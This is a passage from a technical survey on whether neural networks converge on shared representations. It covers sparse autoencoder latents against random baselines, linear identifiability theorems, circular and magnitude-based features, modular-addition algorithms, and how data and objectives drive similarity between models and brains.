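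The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was wider in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated, and the scores fell to near chance. The latents did differ in kind, since only the trained network's latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers.

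The good scores may come from the text itself. Any one word is rare, so its embedding acts like one of the sparse causes in the first two-dimensional example. If an activation is a sparse sum $Dz$, multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same causes along new directions. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even strengthen this sparsity, but leave open which effect matters more.

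Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability test on a GPT-2 with random weights. The labels still scored well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Reappearance across seeds therefore separates trained from untrained networks better than label quality does. However, if sparse causes survive in a random network, SAEs might be expected to find them in every run. They may have failed to because GPT-2 has about 50,000 distinct tokens and these dictionaries had 16,384 latents, so each run may have kept a different subset of tokens. This explanation is untested.

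Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version for Gemma-2-2B, each latent's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

| Test on Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary SAE | Directions held near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from single latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |

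This baseline is not fully random, because the directions can still turn by up to 37 degrees during training. Freezing them completely lowered the variance explained to 0.58, although in one comparison single latents still identified concepts as well as those in an ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a given concept by chance.

The baseline may also help explain why seeds matter. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the directions of ordinary SAEs stay close to where they started and the loss stops improving early. They hypothesise that training mostly makes small adjustments to a random dictionary that is already rich enough. If so, part of what an analyst sees in the latents would come from the starting weights.

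### The shared-tool argument

Checking that latents reappear rules out the arbitrary directions of the Gaussian cloud, but not errors that the tool makes every time. For example, suppose two causes contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that both appear together on 8% of inputs and each appears alone on 1%. An SAE with one latent per cause has an average of 0.18 active latents. An SAE with room for a third latent can place it along the diagonal and represent the common combination with that latent alone, which lowers the average to 0.10. Every run that finds the best solution will therefore include the diagonal, even though it isn't a separate cause.

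If a second network's activations are a rotated or stretched copy of the first's, the combination still lies along a single direction, so the second SAE learns a latent that fires on exactly the same inputs. The diagonal latents then match across seeds and networks, but the next layer of each network may read the two causes separately and never use the diagonal direction. The match depends on how often the causes appear together and on the sparsity penalty, both of which are the same for the two SAEs.

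The argument makes matched latents weaker evidence that networks have such units. It applies to the match between Pythia and Mamba and to the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, where every model's latents came from a procedure with the same bias toward sparse sums. It applies less to the claim that two networks share a space, because the example only works if the activations are already related.

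To find out whether a network uses a latent, researchers have to intervene on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether the effect is limited to that concept. It also advises presenting SAE latents as "one valid approximate decomposition" rather than as the true features. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), where researchers knew the rules that generated the text, SAEs found latents with clear meanings, but intervening on them did not have the intended effects. In a proof of concept, a training objective that used the structure of the data produced latents with predictable effects.

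Results from interventions also need to be compared with a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing latents could change one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving other facts alone. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72, and SAEs held near their random starting directions scored 0.73.

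## Must the shared structure consist of linear directions?

SAEs return sparse sums of directions for any network, so matched latents are weak evidence that networks store features as directions. The strongest argument for shared linear structure is instead a theorem that Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It shows that some models are linearly identifiable, meaning that if two such models make the same predictions, their internals are the same up to a linear map.

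### The identifiability theorem

The theorem covers networks that compute their probabilities from a dot product:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a possible next token. The vector $f(x)$ is the network's representation of the text at its final hidden layer, and $g(y)$ is a vector the network learns for each token. Many image classifiers and contrastive learners have the same form.

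Suppose two networks, with vectors $f,g$ and $f',g'$ of $M$ numbers each, give every token the same probability after every text. For any two tokens $y_A$ and $y_B$, dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)=f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y_A)-g'(y_B)\big).$$

This is a linear equation between $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ with the same coefficients for every text. Now take $M$ pairs of tokens, and make the differences between their vectors the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. The $M$ equations become

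$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=A f'(x)\quad\text{with}\quad A=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top .$$

The matrix $A$ does not depend on the text, and it is invertible if $L$ and $L'$ are. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. It needs at least $M+1$ tokens, which language models easily have. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers.

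The example below has $M=2$ and three tokens. Network 1 gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network 2 gives them (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

| Text | $f$ in network 1 | $f'$ in network 2 | Probability of yes, no, maybe (both networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 |

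The matrix $A$ that turns $f'$ into $f$ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). If the direction $w$ reveals some property in network 1, the direction $A^\top w$ gives exactly the same readings in network 2, because $w\cdot f=(A^\top w)\cdot f'$. For instance, the first neuron's activation in network 1 equals the sum of both neurons' activations in network 2. A property that a linear probe can read in one network is therefore linearly readable in the other.

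The theorem allows angles to differ between networks. Texts 1 and 2 are at right angles in network 1 and 135 degrees apart in network 2. The theorem also does not single out individual directions, because the same calculation works for every $w$, whether or not the network uses $w$ as a unit. It does not even imply that any property lies along a direction. If network 1 arranged some inputs in a circle, network 2 would arrange them in an ellipse, and neither would have a single direction for position around the curve.

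Roeder and colleagues also tested trained networks, whose predictions are never exactly equal. Contrastive learners trained on small photographs became more linearly similar with more data, more training and more neurons. In four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier layers, as the theorem suggests. But the theorem does not cover these models, because their vectors have different numbers of dimensions. The models also had the same developer and similar training, so other explanations are possible.

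### All or none

The theorem concerns one layer and requires a common vocabulary, equal widths and exactly equal probabilities. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed the width and diversity conditions. They proved that two next-token predictors have the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their vectors that affect the predictions. Some parts may not affect them. If $f(x)$ has three numbers but the token vectors all lie in a plane, the part of $f(x)$ perpendicular to the plane has no effect on the predictions and can vary freely.

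They then asked which linear properties all such models must share. In one of their examples, the question "Is the text written in English?" comes after a text. A model represents this question linearly if the same matrix and shift turn its representation of any text into its representation of that text followed by the question, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on the text alone can then predict how the model would answer. If the property lies in the part of the vectors that affects the predictions, either all models that assign the same probabilities have it or none do.

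This could explain why linear properties recur across models, but not why all models have them rather than none. Marconato and colleagues also point out that real models are more regular than their theorem requires. In plots of the vectors' largest principal components, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". The theorem guarantees parallelism only within the part of the vectors that affects predictions, and large distortions in the rest would hide it. These distortions must therefore be small in practice, perhaps because of the architecture or the training algorithm.

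No model of this form can match the true distribution exactly, because the formula gives every token a probability above zero, while some sequences never occur in real text. The proof also covers only models with the same tokens. Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but have not proved it.

### Nearly equal predictions

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can have almost the same probabilities without having almost linearly related representations. Here "almost the same" means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

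Their proof starts with a network whose token vectors all have length $\rho$ and whose representation of each input is closest in direction to the correct token's vector. A second network has the same token vectors but assigns them to the tokens in a different order, and it moves each cluster of inputs along with its token. Both networks give the correct token the highest probability, which approaches 1 as $\rho$ grows. In a numerical example, increasing $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which would be 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001.

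This is because KL divergence weights each token by its probability, while the identifiability theorem depends on the ratios between all the tokens' probabilities. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, one network assigns "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and another assigns it one in a billion. The difference adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence, but it changes the log-ratio of "spaceship" to "cat" by 6.9. Training hardly constrains such ratios, because nearly all the weight is on a few plausible answers.

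Nielsen and colleagues constructed a different distance that compares log-probabilities even when the probabilities are tiny. If two networks are within $\epsilon$ of each other on this distance, and their representations are vectors of $M$ numbers, those representations differ by at most $2M\epsilon$ on a scale where 1 means no linear similarity. For $M = 768$, this bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00065, which is very strict.

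They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in a retrained copy it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had similar test losses, but the average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they illustrate the rearrangement in the proof, but their predictions were not nearly equal. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into a ring, where neighbours can easily change places. In further tests on artificial data, wider networks had closer predictions and more similar representations, which fits the capacity pressure that Huh and colleagues proposed.

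*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) extends this work with a distance based on differences between logits, the dot products that the network turns into probabilities. If two networks are close by this measure, their representations must be linearly similar. The paper also reports that in distillation, a student network trained to copy a teacher by minimising KL divergence can match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. A property that is linearly readable in one real network may therefore not be linearly readable in another that behaves nearly the same.

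### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers mostly study layers before the last one. The theorem doesn't cover these layers, because the network processes their activations further before computing any dot product.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses networks without non-linear functions to show how much freedom the earlier layers can have. A two-layer network of this kind computes $W_2W_1x$. As with the word embeddings multiplied by a random matrix, one can apply any invertible matrix $G$ to the hidden activations and undo it in $W_2$. Since $G$ can vary smoothly, the same function has a continuous family of hidden representations, all related by linear maps. But if the hidden layer has neurons that $W_2$ ignores, those neurons can hold anything, so one network may represent properties that another network computing the same function lacks.

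Non-linear functions can remove much of this freedom. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that if a ReLU network's weights meet certain conditions, the function it computes determines its hidden neurons, up to their order and a positive scale for each, at least among networks with typical weights. The function then fixes individual units, not only a shared space. Some networks don't meet the conditions. For example, if a neuron never switches on, its weights can change without affecting the output. Like the matching theorems of *Contravariance Theory*, the result depends on strong conditions, whereas two trained networks agree only approximately, and usually only on data like their training data.

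*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) claims the first general identifiability result for representations at any layer, including those of next-token predictors. The result requires a local bi-Lipschitz condition, which roughly rules out extreme stretching or squashing of small differences. The paper acknowledges that this condition is difficult to test but cites evidence that common training techniques push networks towards it.

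### Why would a property be linearly readable at all?

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, give one reason to expect "all" rather than "none". In their set-up, the world is a point with $D$ coordinates, and a network receives noisy measurements of it through an unknown non-linear function. The network must answer many yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a straight boundary the point is on.

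Suppose the point has two coordinates and the network's best estimate of it is (0.3, −0.1), with an uncertainty of 0.2 in every direction. The first question is whether $x_1>0$. The estimate is 0.3 from that boundary, or 1.5 times the uncertainty, so the right probability of "yes" is 0.93. The second question is whether $0.6x_1+0.8x_2>0$. The estimate is 0.1 from that boundary, so the probability is 0.69. Anyone who knows these two probabilities can turn them back into distances and solve for both coordinates. A network that always gives the right probabilities must therefore contain the estimate somewhere in its state.

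A linear readout can also recover the estimate if the network computes each probability by applying a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) to a weighted sum of its activations. The S-curve that turns distances into probabilities is almost a sigmoid, so the weighted sums must be roughly proportional to the distances, and the coordinates are a linear function of the distances. Vafidis and colleagues prove this for any number of coordinates, as long as there are at least as many independent questions as coordinates.

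The proof requires noise. Without it, both probabilities would be 1, and we could infer from them only which side of each boundary the point was on. KL divergence has a similar problem, because near-certain predictions leave much of the representation undetermined.

The researchers trained recurrent networks and small Transformers on such tasks, and the predicted representations developed. But the tasks were synthetic, with few coordinates, and the questions had linear boundaries by design. Those boundaries and the network's linear readout do much to produce linear representations. It is unclear how much of next-word prediction consists of such questions. The theorem guarantees that the coordinates lie at right angles only when there are many more questions than coordinates. Otherwise, it again guarantees only a shared space, although the Transformers learned coordinates at right angles with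 only as many questions as coordinates.

### Signal, bias and noise

Bangachev and colleagues start from data and not from a theorem. To make precise their proposal that all networks encode the same sparse table of objects and attributes, they write the representation of an object $X$ as

$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta .$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the object has. This "signal" is the same for every network. $M(X)$ is the strength a particular network gives to each attribute, and the columns of $A$ are the directions it uses for them. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies $M(X)$ and $Z(X)$ entry by entry. $M(X)$ and $A$ make up the "bias", which depends on architecture and training. The last term, $\eta$, is "noise" from having seen too little data.

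The dot product of two objects' representations is then the sum of a term from the attributes they share, a term from directions that are not quite orthogonal, and a term from noise. If the last two terms are small, objects that share many attributes are close together in every network.

How closely this determines the neighbours depends on the parameters. Suppose each object has 32 attributes, their strengths vary by up to 20% from their typical value, and interference and noise together contribute at most 0.1. The bounds of Bangachev and colleagues then imply that two objects with at least 20 attributes in common have a dot product of at least 0.3, and that two objects with a dot product of at least 0.3 have at least five attributes in common. Pairs with five to 19 attributes in common could fall on either side of 0.3, depending on the network. Real dictionaries also probably do not meet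 the worst-case bound on interference. It requires every two directions to have a dot product well below 1/32 (about 0.03), but the largest among 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.09.

To test the signal, they trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on each of 30 sets of representations from 24 text, image and multimodal models. They compared the models by mutual kNN with $k=10$ on samples of 1,000 captioned photographs, first using the dense vectors and then the SAEs' sparse codes. The models usually agreed more on the sparse codes, especially when their modalities differed, and the few exceptions were mostly pairs of the same modality. One family of vision models, trained to fill in hidden patches, differed from the others in its dense vectors, but most of this difference disappeared in the sparse codes.

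With $k=100$, the sparse codes agreed less than the dense vectors. Bangachev and colleagues say that 100 neighbours out of 1,000 cover a fairly global region, where their model does not guarantee agreement. Another possible reason is that two unrelated objects may share very few active latents, so a sparse code has little information for ranking distant objects.

They tested the bias by subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the vectors to unit length, which increased agreement for every pair of models. To test the noise, they compared text-embedding models with language models on single English words, 500 at a time, from the most common to the rarest. Agreement fell roughly linearly as $1/\sqrt{\text{frequency}}$ rose, which matches how the error of a statistical estimate usually scales with the amount of data. The trend held for single-token words, and for nouns,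 verbs and adjectives separately.

These results fit the proposed model but would also fit others. More data would reduce the noise in a network's representation of a word whether or not that representation was a sum of directions. The average representation could also be an offset common to all inputs, whatever kind of code the network uses.

The sparse codes are the most direct evidence, but using SAEs assumes part of the conclusion, because an SAE describes any vectors as sparse sums of directions. The improvement in agreement is still informative, since a poor description could have made the models look less alike. But some of the gain may come from two other steps that, like centring, remove what most inputs have in common. The SAEs subtract an offset that starts at the average activation, and the researchers dropped latents that were active on more than 10% of inputs. Comparing the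 sparse codes with centred dense vectors, and with codes from SAEs that have frozen random directions, would show how much of the gain depends on learned attributes.

Bangachev and colleagues also matched latents one to one across models and found the total correlation thousands of standard deviations above that of shuffled pairs. This rules out independence, which was already unlikely for models that describe the same photographs, but it does not measure how many latents have real counterparts. They acknowledge defects of SAEs, including the lack of canonical units, and note that their models had at most four billion parameters. They also doubt that convergence to pointwise mutual information explains the similarity, partly because a few thousand dimensions may be too few to represent it for billions of inputs.

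### Features on a circle

Some features recur across models but do not correspond to a single direction. In 2024, Engels and colleagues clustered the decoder directions of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found groups of latents that together arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months of the year around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers moved the representation to a different point on the circle, the models' answers changed accordingly.

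A circle suits this task because the days repeat, whereas a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. On the circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so "two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it cannot be split into simpler features that are independent or never occur together. The circle's two coordinates are not independent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

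A linear probe can still read many properties from the circle. The direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday gives both days a reading of 0.90 and every other day 0.22 or less. An analyst could therefore find a direction that separates weekends from weekdays even if the network had no weekend feature. An SAE could give each day its own latent, but the dictionary would not show that the seven latents form a ring. With fewer latents, the SAE would have to combine days, and the directions it learned within the plane could vary with the random seed.

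Circular features, such as the one for days of the week, conflict with the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which every feature is a direction with a strength. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which an activation is a sum of vectors but some features take up a plane. Marconato and colleagues leave open how their results extend to such features. In the simplest case, where the theorem of Roeder and colleagues applies, two models that make the same predictions would both place the days in a plane in the same order, but a circle in one could be an ellipse in the other.

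### Storing information by size

In 2024, Csordás and colleagues described a code that does not fit even the weaker form. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence after reading it one token at a time and updating a single state. The smallest networks stored each position's token at a different order of magnitude instead of in a different direction. In the simplified version below, token a is (1, 0) and token b is (0, 1), and the network adds the second token at one-tenth the strength of the first.

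| Sequence | State | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) | a |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) | b |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) | a |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) | b |

The two neurons always add up to 1.1, so the first contains all the information. Its value is 1.1 or 0.1 when the second token is a, and 1 or 0 when the second token is b. No threshold separates the two cases, so a linear probe cannot read the second token. The network can still recover it by identifying the first token from the larger neuron and subtracting that token's contribution, which leaves only the second token's.

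Larger networks trained on the same task stored the positions in separate linear subspaces. This suggests that networks may use non-linear codes mainly when they have too few dimensions, which would make such codes less of a concern in large models. But under the superposition hypothesis, large models have too few dimensions as well. The experiment also shows that two networks of the same design can solve the same task with different kinds of code.

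### One task, several solutions

Small networks trained on arithmetic provide the clearest test of universality, because researchers can work out the whole algorithm. A common task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. When that number is 7, 5 plus 4 gives 2, just as four days after Saturday is Wednesday.

Networks usually solve this by putting the numbers on circles. For a frequency $\omega$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi\omega a/7$. The order around the circle is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 at frequency 1 and 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 at frequency 2. Suppose one network represents the answer at frequency 1 and another at frequency 2. The nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 6 in the first and 3 and 4 in the second. No number has the same neighbour in both networks, so mutual kNN with $k=2$ is 0. CKA is also 0, and no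 linear map turns one circle into the other.

The two networks can nevertheless make almost the same predictions. If each possible answer has an output vector pointing toward its own point on the circle, the KL divergence between the networks is 0.37 with vectors of length 10, 0.018 at length 20, and about 0.00002 at length 40. Nielsen and colleagues use this rearrangement in their proof, and here it arises from a natural solution to the task. Real networks use several frequencies at once, and the set varies with the random seed, so their similarity is usually partial.

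Even networks that have the same circles may use them differently. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms, which they called the Clock and the Pizza. Let the two inputs be at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The Clock multiplies their coordinates, using

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and the matching formula for the sine, to find the angle of the sum. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to tell the lines apart. But the midpoint's distance from the centre is $|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}|$, which is small when the inputs are nearly opposite. For 0 and 3, it is 0.22 at frequency 1 and 0.90 at frequency 2, so the Pizza works reliably only with several frequencies.

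Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the architecture or the starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and that some networks ran both algorithms in parallel. A similarity score computed only on the input representations would not distinguish the two, because both start with the numbers arranged on the same circles.

In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied a wider class of tasks, such as combining two ways of shuffling five objects. They concluded that every network used the same general method, representing the shuffles as matrices, but that the matrices varied with the random seed. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed a different mechanism for similar networks, based on grouping the shuffles into sets. Researchers can find it hard to agree on the algorithm of even a very small network.

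Later work argues that some of these solutions are the same. McCracken and colleagues proposed in 2025 that networks trained on modular addition all approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. In their account, each frequency provides one piece, and the differences between neurons that earlier researchers had taken as signs of different algorithms are different ways of carrying out the same algorithm. Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared whole groups of neurons in the Clock and Pizza architectures and argued that both learn representations with the same geometry.

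Whether networks converge on one solution therefore depends on how abstractly one describes it. They seem to share a general method but not the frequencies or neurons that implement it. This variation may be partly peculiar to modular addition. Doubling every number from 0 to 6 modulo 7 leaves all the sums correct, so the task doesn't favour frequency 1 over frequency 2, and the choice depends on the random seed. Language has no such symmetry for the days of the week. People mention Monday with Tuesday more often than with Thursday, so the training data favours calendar order in every language model.

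## Does convergence come from shared training data?

Under the conditions of Roeder and colleagues' theorem, networks that make the same predictions have linearly related representations. The theorem does not explain why separately trained networks would make similar predictions. They may have learned from overlapping data, and they may also have similar architectures or training objectives, such as maximizing the probability of the correct next word.

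The cause of convergence matters for interpretability. If networks share features because they were trained on the same web pages, a network trained on other data may lack those features. If the cause is the training objective, the features of next-word predictors need not appear in a network trained to control a robot. If the cause is the architecture, the shared features may only reflect what Transformers compute easily.

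Comparisons of existing models rarely separate the effects of architecture, objective and training data. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with Mamba came close, since the two models had the same objective and training text. Architecture made little difference there, but the comparison can't show how much of the agreement came from the shared text.

### The web as a common source

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also learned from Wikipedia and books. Agreement between two such models is weak evidence about whether a model trained on different data would develop similar representations.

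Even vision models that never see text can learn statistics similar to those a language model learns, because people choose which photographs to take and publish, and they photograph and write about many of the same things. Dogs, weddings and famous buildings are common in both photographs and text, and the insides of drainpipes are rare in both. Some vision models also receive language indirectly. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet learns categories that people had already named.

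"Different data" can mean different examples of the same kind or different kinds of data. Two networks trained on separate halves of a photo collection share no images, but both were trained on the same kinds of scene. Their training data differ much less than photographs differ from microscope slides.

### Similar objectives

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt et al., 2024) tests whether the similarity of two vision models depends on the images used to measure it. The paper computes linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 models on each of 23 datasets, which range from everyday photographs to satellite and medical images. It then correlates the pairs' scores on one dataset with their scores on another.

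A high correlation means that the pairs keep their ranking, even if their scores change. For example, if three pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on flowers and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on medical scans, the correlation is 1, even though two of the pairs are much less similar on the scans. Across all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.76.

The training objective affected this consistency most, while architecture and size had little effect. Self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images, had the most consistent rankings. Pairs of a classifier and an image-text model, which learns to match pictures with captions, were the least consistent. The objective was still the most important factor when Ciernik and colleagues replaced linear CKA with RSA or with a version of CKA that emphasises nearby inputs.

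The image-text models were also the most similar to one another, but this can't be attributed to their training objective alone. Several were trained on the same web collections, such as LAION-2B, and none were trained on ImageNet. All the models trained on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 categories, were classifiers. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of objective and data overlap in their sample.

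They also compared four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with the same four designs trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. The networks trained on scenes had more consistent rankings, perhaps because a narrower domain allows fewer solutions. But four networks form only six pairs, so each correlation is based on six points. Ciernik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues, which found that training data is a key influence on similarity, possibly more important than architecture or objective.

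Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds for some datasets and not for others. Accurate models had similar representations on datasets of one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, but many pairs of accurate models had low CKA on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs with rich backgrounds allow several successful strategies. They did not subtract the similarity expected by chance, but pure noise in layers of 1,000 neurons would score only about 0.09 on 10,000 images, the most they used for linear CKA.

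### Overlapping examples and overlapping tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks and varied the fraction of training examples that the two networks in each pair had in common, from none to all. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture and the same number of training examples. The networks were image classifiers, image generators and language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. In nearly every case, CKA rose steadily with the fraction of common examples, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

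Although the two training sets shared no examples, they came from the same collection. The experiment therefore measures the effect of seeing the same examples, not the effect of learning from sources with different contents.

In another experiment, the two networks trained on partly overlapping sets of image categories or text collections. CKA usually rose with the number they shared. On two image datasets, however, networks with fewer categories in common were more similar on familiar pictures. Sharing a category also means sharing its pictures, so this experiment changes the data and the task together.

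To separate the effects of the images from those of the labels, Li, Vu and colleagues built a set of images that each show a shape and a digit in some colour. They trained every network on the same images and changed only the labels.

| Task overlap | First network learns | Second network learns | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Partial (one of three versions) | Shape and digit | Shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
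| Full | Shape, digit and colour | Shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

CKA rose with the overlap between tasks, even though the images stayed the same. A theorem by Vafidis and colleagues suggests why. A network must encode whatever its answers depend on, and a network that names shapes does not need to encode digits.

But the number of classes grows with the overlap. At full overlap, both networks must preserve everything that varies in these simple pictures, which may make them alike whether or not their labels match. Huh and colleagues predict such an effect, but it would come from the number of demands on each network, not from the demands being the same. Comparing two networks trained on equally detailed but unrelated labels would help separate these causes.

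Li, Vu and colleagues then estimated the mutual information between the amount of overlap and CKA, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 for both together. Mutual information reflects how reliably CKA changes with overlap, not how much it changes, so these figures don't show that tasks matter more than data. A rise in CKA from 0.80 to 0.82 with no scatter could give higher mutual information than a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 with a lot of scatter. The figures also come from different networks and datasets.

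The experiments are good evidence that both causes operate in small networks, but they don't show which has the larger effect. Li, Vu and colleagues name their reliance on CKA as a limitation. They don't describe any null calibration, and although the layers in each comparison had the same width, networks that separate more classes may use more dimensions, which would raise the CKA score expected by chance.

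### Brains and image models

A brain has a different architecture from any artificial network and did not learn from a web archive. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tested what makes a vision model brain-like. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised model, varying model size, training length and image type. They compared the models with functional MRI scans (which track blood flow) of eight people looking at natural scenes, and with magnetic recordings of brain activity from four people.

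Their main score uses a linear map that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the model's activations. It is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on images not used to fit the map. For the largest model, the average score over the brain rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and the best single point reached 0.45. Half of this increase in the average came in about the first 2% of training. Regions further from the primary visual cortex, where visual processing in the cortex begins, took longer to match, with a correlation of 0.91 between distance and time.

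Model size had a small, consistent effect. Four models trained on the same 1.7 billion images scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, from smallest to largest. The largest had about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 11% higher.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 comparisons of language models with brain scans. Several found that larger models match the brain better. Part of that gain may come from the method, because a wider model gives the linear map from model to brain more numbers to work with. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues, also covered in the review, found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.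 Matching a brain therefore doesn't seem to require web-scale text, although the models trained on less text still learned from human language.

To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one model on 10 million images each. One was trained on pictures people had taken of their surroundings, from sources such as Instagram and street views, another on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells. Image type affected similarity to the brain independently of model size and training length, and the largest models trained on the most pictures of everyday surroundings were the most similar.

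This result supports the view that data determine where networks converge, since people also learn to see from everyday surroundings. But the test images were everyday scenes too, so a model trained on cells may score badly because it has never processed such pictures. The experiment doesn't show how that model would compare with a person if both were shown cells.

### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models converge in five simulated environments, including a maze and a task with a rope. In each model, a frozen vision network turned camera images into activations, and a small Transformer learned to predict the next activations. The models differed only in their vision network, which was SigLIP (an image-text model), MAE (trained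 to fill in hidden patches), ResNet-18 (a convolutional classifier) or one of four sizes of DINOv2.

Li, Ma and colleagues used mutual kNN to compare the Transformers with a reference Transformer built on the smallest DINOv2. The Transformers that received SigLIP or MAE activations became more similar to the reference during training in most environments, while the one built on ResNet remained dissimilar. Mutual kNN was usually lower after the Transformers' first pass through the data than between the frozen vision networks, and often rose again by the tenth pass, so the Transformers' similarity was not simply carried over from the vision networks. After 20 to 50 passes, the general pattern was the same, but the scores no longer rose consistently.

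Poor performance doesn't fully explain why ResNet is the outlier. In the maze, the ResNet model reached its goal 76% of the time, compared with 72–74% for the three larger DINOv2 models, yet it was still the least similar to the reference. This suggests that competence at the same task in the same environment isn't enough for convergence.

For the models that did converge, the experiment is a weak test of independence because the Transformers shared an architecture, an objective and the same simulated data, and their vision networks had all already learned from large collections of internet photographs. Li, Ma and colleagues averaged the mutual kNN scores over layers, which avoids the inflation from choosing the best pair, but they did not calibrate the scores against a null.

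They also joined the first three layers of one Transformer to the last three of another through a small trained adapter, a test called model stitching. DINOv2's first layers joined to SigLIP's last layers succeeded 90% of the time in the maze and 62% in a harder environment with a wall, where the separate models had reached 90% and 86%. MAE's first layers joined to DINOv2's last layers reached 74% in the maze but only 2% with the wall. The models could use each other's activations in some cases, but not reliably.

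### Models of brain recordings

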